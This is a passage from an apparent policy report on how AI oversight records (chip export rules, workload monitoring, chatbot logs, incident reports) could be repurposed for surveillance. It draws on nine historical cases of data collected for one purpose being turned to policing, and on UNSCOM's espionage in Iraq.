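Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of what the rule calls total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.

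The rule covers corporate headquarters and large amounts of computing, so it does not require the names of individual users. But a data centre that wants to keep its supply of chips has to find out who owns its customers and how much computing each one uses, and keep those records up to date. The smallest step towards surveillance would be to ask for each user's nationality instead of each company's headquarters. Lowering the computing threshold would extend the rule to individuals more slowly, until at one chip it covered a student who rents a processor for a weekend.

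### Workload monitoring

When a data centre trains a large model, thousands of chips draw power in step for weeks and exchange large amounts of data with each other. A chatbot service handles many small, separate requests and gets busier when its users are awake. A monitor can often tell the two workloads apart from power readings, network traffic and the chips' own counters, without seeing any of the data. None of the laws discussed here requires such monitoring yet, so there are no statutory limits on it to examine.

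How much this exposes depends on how detailed the readings are. Hourly power use for a whole building reveals almost nothing about any of its customers, but a tap that records the size and timing of every packet on a network cable can reveal a lot, even if everything is encrypted. Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, which leaves a pattern in the traffic. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that software trained on these patterns could recognise conversations about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. In a simulation where one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic, the software found 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms for many of the 28 models they tested. Several AI companies have since added random padding to hide the pattern.

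An observer who wanted names would still have to link the traffic to a customer, for example through an internet address. But the result undermines the common assurance that monitoring a computer's behavior is harmless as long as nobody reads the content. An operator might turn this kind of monitor into a surveillance tool only by taking finer readings, or by moving the tap from a training cluster to one that serves the public. The privacy-preserving designs in the previous section would help by letting only a summary leave the building.

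### Prompt scanning and chat logs

AI companies already scan what people type. Typically, a small model called a classifier scores each message for signs of misuse such as weapons research, fraud or child abuse. If the score is high enough, the service may refuse to answer, suspend the account or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. The company can link the text to an account, which usually has an email address and often a payment card. Of all the records in AI oversight, these reveal the most about individuals, and companies began keeping them without any safety law requiring it.

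AI companies mostly set their own rules for how long they keep data. OpenAI normally removes a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. A company can change the list of topics its scanner looks for, and users would probably not notice.

A scanner's operator can also expand its use by passing on more of what it finds. In August 2025 OpenAI explained that reviewers might contact the police if a user posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, its systems had flagged violent conversations by a user in Canada. Staff discussed telling the police, decided that the case did not meet the company's standard, and banned the account. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI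 then quickly lowered its threshold for sharing private conversations with the police. Many people would say it should have done so earlier, but opponents of standing monitoring would expect a notorious crime to lead to this kind of change.

The most extensive secondary use so far came from a copyright lawsuit. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations from most consumer accounts, including conversations users had chosen to erase, but excluded business and education customers on certain plans. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, but it had to keep much of what it had already saved.

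One ChatGPT user tried to intervene in the case, arguing that the order amounted to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang refused, pointing out that a private company was storing the data only for a lawsuit. She was right that nobody in government was reading the conversations. But millions of people had deleted text expecting it to disappear, and a single ruling in a lawsuit they had no part in preserved it.

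The publishers then got access to a sample. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. OpenAI later tried to substitute the results of keyword searches, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026, partly because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the police have tapped. A protective order restricts what the publishers may do with the sample. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves by describing their job, their town or a lawsuit they are involved in.

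Police also want the same records for criminal investigations. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported on what appeared to be the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify someone from their prompts. A suspected administrator of child-abuse websites had told an undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent that he used ChatGPT, and had repeated two of his prompts. One was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents asked OpenAI for the identity of the person who had typed it, as well as that person's other conversations and payment details. OpenAI supplied some data, but the investigators had by then identified their suspect in other ways.

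The crime was serious and the agents had a warrant, but they used it to find out who had written a harmless sentence, whereas a traditional warrant is for the papers of a named suspect. The same method would work for identifying the writer of a sentence criticising a president.

Such demands were still rare. In the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user information and disclosed data from 132 accounts. These figures are low enough to rule out routine bulk access through the requests OpenAI counted, but they date from before most police forces had much experience requesting such data.

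### Incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. An incident report contains the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The largest developers must also regularly give the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

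None of this requires a user's name or conversation. A person might still appear in the description, for instance if someone had used a model to attempt a mass killing. The smallest worrying change would be a rule requiring companies to attach the relevant logs.

The act exempts the reports from California's public-records law. It also lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Users' privacy is not on that list. The act also doesn't restrict what recipients may do with a report or set a date for deleting it. These gaps matter little while the reports are a few plain sentences about an AI system, but the same terms would be poor protection for a file of conversations.

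New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it to follow much of California's text, including the rules that let developers redact sensitive material from what they publish. It gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Because its duties are so varied, the department could find more secondary uses for these reports than an emergency office could, though a report of an incident at an AI developer would seldom help it supervise a bank.

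Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is stricter. It tells authorities to request only data strictly necessary for assessing an AI system's risk and exercising their powers under the act, and to delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose. This is the clearest limit on reuse in any of these texts, and an American legislature could adopt it in one sentence.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

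Amodei's outline would require outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, where they might see unreleased models, safety tests, internal messages and records of how employees use the company's systems. Their notes would identify employees, and could identify customers if the company shared its usage logs to show how a model behaved in practice. Someone investigating whether a model had deceived its users would have a good reason to ask for those logs.

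Much would depend on the contract, which could limit the evaluator to test conversations, require any real conversations to stay on the company's computers, and specify who may receive reports. Without such terms, the smallest change towards surveillance would be an instruction to report any crime the evaluator came across. This would sound reasonable, but it would turn a safety tester into a permanent police informant with an employee's access. The danger would mostly be to the company's own staff, unless the evaluator could browse customer data.

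### From chips to conversations

The table gives each mechanism in its ordinary form. "Limits" refers to the texts discussed above, some of which never took effect.

| Mechanism | Main data | Identifies people? | Smallest change to surveillance | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Chip identifier, time, reply delay | Hardly ever | Cover laptops and phones | Data-centre chips outside the US only; no deletion date |
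| Site audit | Address, serial numbers, missing chips | Some staff | Copy the customer list | None specific to auditors' notes |
| Training and data-centre register | Location, computing power, safety tests | A few executives | Add customers' names | Strong against publication; no deletion date |
| Cloud customer checks | Name, payment, contact details, log-ins | Yes | Include every small customer | Two-year minimum retention; lawful requests allowed |
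| Workload monitoring | Power, traffic, chip counters | Sometimes, if detailed | Take finer readings | No statute yet |
| Prompt scanning | Conversations, scores, account details | Yes, intimately | Change the list of topics | Mostly company policy |
| Incident reports | Date and short description | Seldom | Attach the logs | California: no public access, broad sharing; EU: necessity and deletion |
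| Resident evaluators | Tests, internal records, notes | Staff, perhaps users | Add a duty to report crimes | Mostly contract |

The risk to individuals rises sharply when a record names a customer, and again when it includes what the customer wrote. Customer checks record who the customer is, and chat logs also record what they wrote. Location checks and registers of huge training runs record neither, so they are poor tools for finding a migrant or a dissident. A government could still misuse them against a company or a foreign country, which may be serious.

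Investigators can also connect the layers, so a record with no information about people can lead to one that has it. In the Rotterdam case, the police would learn from the chip register which company runs the chips. That company's customer file might identify an account holder, and an AI provider's logs might show what the account holder had asked for. Each step would need a separate request to a different data holder, under its own law.

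In an ordinary fraud case, though, the chip register would save detectives very little work. Public internet records usually show which company controls a server's address, so detectives could often start with the customer file. The register would help most with a data centre hidden from the internet, which is also the kind an AI inspector would most want to find. The conversations would be much more useful to the police, and companies already store them.

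## Surveillance systems that were turned to ordinary policing

Police have often obtained records that somebody else collected for another purpose, and governments have often used powers well beyond the danger that justified them. This section covers nine cases from the past 25 years, drawing on audits, court rulings, official statistics, answers to parliaments and press investigations to show what officials promised, what happened next and how the public found out. It leaves out others, such as the NSA's bulk phone records and British councils' use of surveillance powers. Six of the nine involve the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments hurriedly built or borrowed monitoring systems for a real emergency. Those six are probably the closest precedents for emergency monitoring of AI, although the systems mostly recorded people's movements, which few AI proposals would do.

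### Powers that already covered the data

Often no legislature has to decide anything, because a general police power already covers the new data or the new kind of case.

Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, lets federal agents search a home or an office and tell the occupant later. A judge must first issue a warrant and accept that immediate notice could, for example, lead someone to flee or destroy evidence. The Justice Department urged Congress to pass the section so that agents could investigate terrorism "without tipping off terrorists," according to Truthout's *Peekaboo I See You*. But the section covered any federal crime and had no expiry date. By 2005, FBI Director Robert Mueller was praising the warrants as a tool against both terrorism and "serious criminal conduct."

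Drug investigators became the main users of delayed-notice warrants. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* lists 10,183 requests in fiscal year 2012, of which 8,307 concerned drugs, 219 immigration and 58 terrorism. In 2013, terrorism accounted for 51 of 11,129 requests, according to Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing*. In 2014, the Administrative Office counted 10,706 drug requests and 38 terrorism requests. The number of drug requests for every terrorism request therefore rose from about 143 in 2012 to about 282 in 2014.

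These totals overstate the number of searches because they include requests to extend an earlier delay. Mother Jones' *PATRIOT Act Warrants Used More For Drugs Than For Terrorism* (2014) listed a rise from 47 warrants in 2001–03 to 11,129 in 2013 without separating out the extensions. Requests for new warrants alone numbered 5,606 in 2012 and 7,627 in 2014. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, there were 16,987 such requests in 2023; 72 per cent concerned drugs, and judges denied only 73 requests.

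Nobody had to break or reinterpret the law, because Congress had written the power to cover every federal crime, even though the Justice Department had promoted it by its most frightening use. The public can follow the result only because the 2005 renewal of the act required the courts to publish yearly figures.

In Singapore, too, the government promised narrower use of the data than the law allowed. It launched TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones, and later small tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and kept an encrypted list of nearby devices for 25 days. Under the privacy statement, the health ministry would use any data it received solely for contact tracing. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the same at a press conference on 8 June, as the opposition politician Giam (2021) later reminded parliament in *TraceTogether and police investigations*. The murder that led police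 to request the data had already taken place before that press conference.

The police relied on section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. In late October a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure police would not use TraceTogether data in murder cases. Balakrishnan asked his staff, who told him that the code applied and that the police had already made one request, according to Mothership (2021). The government discussed the matter internally for two months before disclosing the power on 4 January 2021, in an answer to a member of parliament's question (Tan, 2021, *Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used for Criminal Investigations*). Officials changed the privacy statement that afternoon.

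Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told parliament the next day, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," referring to the Criminal Procedure Code. His explanation is plausible, and it is more troubling for AI monitoring than a lie would be, because a minister may sincerely promise that officials will use a register only in emergencies without knowing which general powers apply to it. Keeping TraceTogether data on people's own devices did not solve the problem either, because the police could order a person to hand over the phone or token.

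Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) admitted the government's error on 8 January and promised a law. Parliament passed it on 2 February. Under the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021):

- Public agencies could use the data only for contact tracing, and police only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, kidnapping, terrorism and rape.
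- These limits overrode every other written law, including the Criminal Procedure Code.
- A person could refuse an order that broke the limits, and an official who misused the data faced up to two years in prison.
- Ministers could not add to the list of offences without going back to parliament.
- Once a minister decided that the pandemic no longer required a system, its administrators had to stop collecting and delete what they held.

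The law restrained the police but made permanent an exception that the original promise had ruled out. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition speaker complained that some of the categories were loosely defined. One covers serious sexual assault "such as" rape, and the speaker asked who besides the investigator would decide whether an incident qualified. The party still voted for the bill.

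In practice the exception stayed very small. In April 2022 the home affairs minister said that the police had asked for TraceTogether data only once, for the May 2020 murder (Shanmugam, 2022, *Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal Investigations*). His answer did not cover SafeEntry, the separate system that recorded visits to buildings. By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted the data from both systems and dismantled their servers, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024). The police, however, will keep the murder-case data indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

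The programme also kept public support. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined. Giam pointed out that these figures would not include people who lost trust and paused the app, as any user could.

### Four answers to one police request

Australian states ran similar check-in systems at the same time, so we can compare how each responded when police asked for the records.

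Western Australia launched its SafeWA app in November 2020. Premier Mark McGowan promised on Facebook that only the health department's authorised contact tracers would be able to see the data, as Australian Times reported. Police first applied for the data on 14 December. By the end of May they had approached the health department seven times, six of them with orders from justices of the peace, and had obtained data three times, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. The cases included a murder and a stabbing, but also an assault that had cut someone's lip.

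The auditor general found out about the police access in March 2021 by asking the health department who had used the data. McGowan learned of it in April and asked the police to stop, but the commissioner, Chris Dawson, declined. He said that police may use any information unless a law expressly forbids it, and that the app's terms had allowed lawful disclosure, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. Dawson was right about the terms, though few users would have read them. In June, the Parliament of Western Australia banned such access in *Protection of Information* (2021).

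The ban protected the check-in records but not other pandemic data. Police also acknowledged accessing data from border-crossing passes 22 times during serious investigations, according to the Office of the Auditor General Western Australia's *COVID-19 Contact Tracing System* (2022). Contact tracers, in turn, had used CCTV footage and public-transport card records. The health department was also paying for changes that would let it reuse its contact-tracing database for other diseases.

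In Queensland, police obtained a warrant for check-in records in June 2021 after a police gun and taser went missing in a pub. They wanted to identify a group reported for acting suspiciously. A more thorough search of the pub then turned up the gun, InnovationAus reported. The police began requiring a deputy commissioner to approve any future application, and the government considered a ban. The state's privacy commissioner later told a parliamentary committee that a clear legal prohibition might help keep public trust, according to InDaily Qld's *Queensland police keep too many secrets* (2021).

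Victorian officials refused three police requests for QR code check-in data in December 2020, as InnovationAus reported in *Victoria won’t prevent police accessing QR code check-in data*. The health department later turned down requests from the federal police and from Illion, a credit-checking firm that wanted to update its data on active businesses. iTnews obtained the records of these requests under freedom-of-information law and reported on them in *AFP, Vic Police and Illion requested Victorian QR code data*. No statute specifically banned such use at the time, so the outcome depended on the officials who held the data, though they might have had to comply with a warrant. In December 2021 the state made it an offence to use contact-tracing information for other purposes, with exceptions such as imminent threats to life.

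*Calls for the police to stop accessing check in data* (Galloway, 2021) reports that South Australia, the Northern Territory and the federal government's tracing app had specific protections by September 2021. Nothing suggests that police obtained records from those systems.

### Access that broke the rules

Germany's best-known case of police using contact-tracing data came after a national ban on the practice. In the summer of 2020, police in several states looked through the paper guest lists that restaurants kept for contact tracing. In November, the federal parliament restricted the use of such lists to health authorities. Many states then bought licences for Luca, an app that recorded visits to restaurants and other venues. Luca encrypted each visit twice, so no one could read the record unless both a health office and the venue cooperated.

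In late November 2021 a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors persuaded the local health office to obtain the restaurant's data from Luca, a Covid tracing app, and contacted 21 possible witnesses, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). The health office reportedly simulated an infection to get the restaurant to release the records. Prosecutors admitted that there had been "no legal basis" and said they regretted it, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings within days of the first press reports, according to *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022).

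The Mainz case is a small test of shared control, which some designs for AI monitoring rely on. The encryption worked, and no single party could have read the records alone, but one key-holder wanted to help the police and apparently misled the other. Independent key-holders offer little protection if they cannot check why someone is asking for their key.

A ban can also miss data that already exists. On 24 November 2020, just after the federal ban took effect, prosecutors in Koblenz seized contact records with a judge's prior approval while investigating threats made against a witness in a courthouse that October. A minister reported to the state parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, that the ban's wording covered only records collected under the new provision. Singapore's law closed this gap by applying to data the government collected "before, on or after" the date it took effect.

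In a much worse case, officials in Henan province used China's Covid health codes against bank depositors. The codes classified people as green, yellow or red according to their risk of infection, and a red code kept its holder out of trains, shops and offices. In April 2022, a little over two years after the codes came into use, several rural banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits. Depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, that June to demand their money found that their codes had turned red, although they had no known exposure to the virus.

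They compared their experiences online, and Chinese newspapers took up the story. The city's disciplinary authorities then reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Only 446 had come to Zhengzhou, and 871 had scanned a code from elsewhere. The authorities punished five officials, two of whom lost their posts. No law had authorised the red codes, and even a state with few limits on surveillance treated them as an abuse.

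Health codes differ from the other systems here because they acted on people directly. Someone with a list of visitors still has to find them, while a red code stopped its holder at the next door. Hardware that needs permission to keep running can also be stopped directly. The Zhengzhou officials could target the depositors because each person had a separate code. Buterin's proposed signatures would not allow such targeting, because they would keep either all machines running or none.

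### New laws for old databases

The European Union opened Eurodac, its fingerprint database for asylum seekers, to police through an almost entirely public process. Eurodac began operating in January 2003 solely to help determine which country should handle a person's asylum claim. By 2007, national governments were calling for police access. In 2012 Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that already having the data was no reason to use it for something else. The EU still adopted a regulation in 2013 that let police search Eurodac from July 2015 when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, though they had to try certain other databases first.

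A further regulation, adopted in 2024 and applying from June 2026, makes Eurodac a general tool of migration control. It adds facial images, lowers the minimum age for collecting biometric data from 14 to six, and supports the identification and return of people who are in the EU without permission. Legislators debated every step, but people who gave fingerprints in 2003 had no say in the later changes, and most asylum seekers cannot vote in the countries that made those changes.

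Israel made a similar change within days. Under a 2002 law the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, receives phone companies' records of calls and locations, mainly for use against terrorism. In March 2020 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that the service would trace people who had been near Covid-19 patients. The cabinet authorised this overnight through emergency regulations, before a parliamentary committee had finished examining the plan. In April the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could continue only if parliament passed a statute for it, which it did that July. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to patients who would not cooperate with human contact tracers.

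The cabinet brought back broader tracking for a few days in late 2021, when the Omicron variant appeared. Higgs's ratchet theory would predict this kind of revival, although its quick end also fits Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency powers can recede.

Another use came closer to policing than contact tracing, which is public health. During the unrest in Jerusalem in May 2021, Palestinians received text messages accusing them of violence at the al-Aqsa mosque and warning that they would face consequences. The senders had apparently picked them by their phones' locations, and some recipients said they had only been praying, working or living nearby. The Shin Bet could reply that such violence is a matter of state security and therefore part of its normal job, but a purpose that broad makes it hard to say when the service has gone beyond it.

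### Searches across a shared network

American police use roadside cameras that record the number plate, time and place of every passing car. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, sells these cameras mainly as a way to solve local crimes like car theft. Its customers can share their data, so an officer in one town can search cameras across the country. The officer types in a reason for each search, and the system keeps a log.

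In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of logs that researchers had obtained from police in Danville, Illinois, through a public-records request. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches by local and state police around the country that appeared to be for immigration enforcement, with reasons such as "ICE" (the federal immigration agency). ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but officers who already had access to the network ran searches for the agency. Some of the searches included cameras in Illinois, where a state law in force since January 2024 bans the use of license-plate data for immigration enforcement.

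A state audit then found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. In August 2025 the company paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. It also began blocking searches of cameras in certain states when the stated reason was immigration, but an officer can evade that filter by typing "investigation" as the reason. Dozens of towns and cities have since ended or suspended their contracts.

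ICE can combine such records with others once it obtains them. Its ImmigrationOS platform combines government and commercial data to help choose whom to target, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026). Mackler argues that governments tend to build surveillance first for non-citizens, who have the fewest legal protections, and then extend it to everyone else. Eurodac began with asylum seekers, but its later uses still concern mainly migrants. The plate readers went in the opposite direction, from all drivers to immigrants. These two cases support the simpler claim that people with little political power are exposed to new uses wherever the system started.

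### What the cases have in common

The gap in the table is the time from when a system started, or became widely used, to its first known use for another purpose.

| System | Original promise or purpose | First known other use | Gap | Legal route | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US delayed-notice warrants | Catching terrorists | Ordinary crime, mostly drugs | Little or none | Power in the original text | Compulsory statistics | Use kept growing |
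| TraceTogether, Singapore | Contact tracing only | Murder inquiry | Under eight months | Existing police power | Citizen's and MP's questions | Law limiting police use; deletion in 2024 |
| SafeWA, Western Australia | Contact tracers only | Criminal investigation | Weeks | Existing police power | Auditor's questions | Statutory ban |
| Check In Qld, Queensland | Contact tracing | Missing police gun and taser | Months | Warrant | Press reports | Stricter police approval |
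| Luca, Germany | Health authorities only | Witnesses to a fatal fall | Months | None; broke a federal ban | Press reports | Apology and official proceedings |
| Shin Bet phone data, Israel | State security | Covid-19 tracing | 18 years | Emergency regulations, then statute | Government announcement | Court limits |
| Health codes, Henan | Infection control | Blocking bank depositors | Over two years | None; officials broke the rules | Depositors' posts | Five officials punished |
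| Eurodac, EU | Assigning asylum claims | Police searches | 12 years | New regulation | Open legislation | Wider use for migration control |
| Flock plate readers, US | Local crime | Immigration searches | Years; varies by town | Existing access, against state law in places | Public-records request | Federal pilots paused; contracts ended |

Only two of the nine, Eurodac and the Shin Bet's data, needed a new law or regulation for the new use, so someone watching only for new legislation would have missed the other seven. In five, officials used powers or access they already had, although some of the plate searches broke state law. In Mainz and Henan, officials had no valid authority. Sweden's surveillance laws, which parliament widened by statute over forty years, are therefore a poor guide to how most of these changes happened.

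Systems were also turned to policing sooner when police could use existing powers. This took weeks in Western Australia and less than eight months in Singapore, while the two changes that required new law came after 12 and 18 years. Part of this difference comes from the sample, because most Covid-19 apps lasted only two to four years, too short a time for slow changes to appear. Still, the early cases suggest that a five-year review would come late. If police can already demand the records held by an AI regulator, their first request could arrive before the regulator publishes its first annual report.

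The slow changes tended to be larger and harder to reverse. Police obtained tracing data once in Singapore and three times in Western Australia, and both governments passed restrictions within months of finding out. Eurodac's new purposes apply to everyone in the database, and the EU has extended them. Section 213 is the exception because it grew to thousands of warrants a year without a new law. Nobody had made a clear promise about it that officials would be embarrassed to break.

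An AI regulator could copy Singapore's most useful clause, which made the country's limits override every other law. Neither McGowan's Facebook post nor a privacy statement could do that, and the confidentiality clause in the proposed Chip Security Act does not.

The cases are weaker evidence about registers of chips. All nine systems revealed where individuals were, who they were or what they kept at home, which is what detectives usually need. A list of serial numbers in data centres would not have helped police find a murderer or the missing taser. The closest AI equivalents to the nine systems are customer records and chat logs.

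### Why the cases give no rate

These nine examples don't show that emergency monitoring nearly always spreads to policing, because the systems are on the list because they spread. As Koops observed, writers mostly use the term "function creep" as a criticism, and a writer looking for examples to criticise will not choose a database that was only ever used for its original purpose.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that one system in ten is turned to another use, and that half of those become widely known, compared with one in a hundred of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 59 would be widely known, and 50 of those would have been turned to another use. That is about 85 per cent of the widely known systems, even though 90 per cent of all systems kept to their original purpose.

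Some misuse never comes to light, which biases the examples in the opposite direction. Western Australia's health department kept no record of who had viewed files in its main contact-tracing database, so neither the department nor the auditor could have known whether staff were snooping. Singapore's case came to light because a citizen happened to ask the right question. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the examples suggest.

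A fair sample would have to start with a list of systems chosen without knowing how they were later used, such as every monitoring programme that a group of countries authorised between 2000 and 2010. Researchers would record each system's stated purpose at launch and decide in advance what would count as another use. They would follow every system for the same period, perhaps 15 years, and search equally hard for other uses in each. A system that closed after three years would count as three years of observation, not 15. The researchers would also have to distinguish a single request in a murder case from thousands of routine searches, and record how useful the data were to the police.

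Even the first step is difficult, because governments don't publish complete lists of the systems they use. Mackler reports that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory showed only 23. A sample drawn from that inventory would have missed almost half of ICE's tools, quite possibly the more sensitive ones.

No published study seems to have attempted such a sample. The nearest thing is a legislature asking every police force the same question. Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Luca-App* (2022) records a question from a Green member who asked, after the Mainz case, whether anything similar had happened in that state. Bavaria's government asked its police units a similar question and told the Bayerischer Landtag that they knew of no cases involving Luca data. One unit said that a bar owner had given officers a page of a guest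 list, unasked, after an attempted killing, and that they had not used it. Such answers are valuable because they include places where nothing happened, but they rely on the police to report on themselves.

The Australian check-in systems are a very rough sample, but one not selected by outcome, since all eight states and territories had one. By September 2021, after about a year, police were known to have sought the data in three of the eight and obtained it in two, or 25 per cent. With so few systems, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 65 per cent, and even that assumes that the states acted independently and that every case came to light. After the Western Australian case became public, other states had a warning, which an AI regulator might not get.

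The earlier comparison between building early and waiting depended on *a*, the chance that somebody would misuse an early system. These cases show that *a* is not negligible for data that identify people, and that a spoken promise does little to reduce it, but we can't estimate its value from them. For chip registers and power meters, there is hardly any record to examine.

We know how few delayed-notice warrants concern terrorism only because Congress required yearly counts of them by type of offence. Legislators could, at little expense, require similar reporting for AI oversight records, listing every request by agency, purpose and outcome, including refusals. The reporting would have to cover every register from the day it opens, because no one would know yet which ones the police would want.

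## What weapons inspection shows about monitoring facilities

Chip registers, power meters and site visits would mostly collect information about machines and buildings, so their closest precedent is arms control rather than contact tracing. Chesterman (2006) observed that arms-control agreements in effect create a right to collect the specific intelligence they require. In Iraq in the 1990s, the United States used that kind of access to collect much more than that.

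### How UNSCOM came to be used for espionage

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It assigned the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Many people expected the job to take no more than a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. National governments lent and paid for almost all of UNSCOM's staff.

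UNSCOM's inspectors accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and oversaw or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq kept hiding weapons and documents, so UNSCOM looked for ways to eavesdrop on the people hiding them.

In 1995 an American inspector, Scott Ritter, proposed that teams carry commercial radio scanners. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the idea in 1996. Inspectors recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's security services and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. UNSCOM soon lost control of the results. That September Ekeus complained to the CIA director that his commission had run three of these missions and had "been denied access to the data" (Gellman, 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*).

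In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the messages to the NSA. Washington shared what it considered relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. American officials confirmed this in a January 1999 Washington Post article, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* They described the extra material as a bonus that had proved of little value. They also had a reasonable defence, since the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for one kind of message would pick up the other.

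That defence doesn't cover a separate operation that used UNSCOM's camera network, which eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. UNSCOM had no use for these communications and didn't know about the antennas. American officials told Gellman that they had weighed the risk of discrediting an international inspection system and accepted it, partly because they thought discovery was unlikely.

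The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than the evidence for the scanners. Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, and the US government neither confirmed nor denied the story. Ekeus thought it couldn't be true, because the relays stood outdoors and Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart. But if Gellman's sources were right, the supplier of the monitoring equipment had used it for another purpose without telling the inspectors.

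### What it cost the inspections

Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The main press reports of espionage came in January, so they can't have caused the break, although an article published by FAS (1999) said that the revelations "ultimately killed UNSCOM". Iraq had, however, been complaining about espionage for years.

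They did make it harder for UNSCOM to return. Its chairman, Richard Butler, announced in February that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for the commission's abolition. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999, with four countries abstaining. China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). The Acronym Institute recorded that inspections resumed only on 27 November 2002. UNMOVIC later found that after full monitoring began, Iraq worked on banned missiles only in the years when inspectors were away.

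The earlier calculation about building early treated the harm of misuse, *M*, separately from *d*, the amount by which monitoring reduces the chance of catastrophe. UNSCOM's history suggests that misuse can also reduce *d*, because a state that catches inspectors spying may expel them. In the earlier example, the chance of misuse was 0.4, and *d* had to be at least 1.3 percentage points for building early to be worthwhile. Suppose that monitoring would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2 points if it stayed in place, but that any misuse led to expulsion before the monitoring had done any good. The expected reduction would then be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points, which is too small. So even people who mainly care about preventing a catastrophe have a reason to want strict limits on secondary use.

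### Rules for a cleaner inspectorate

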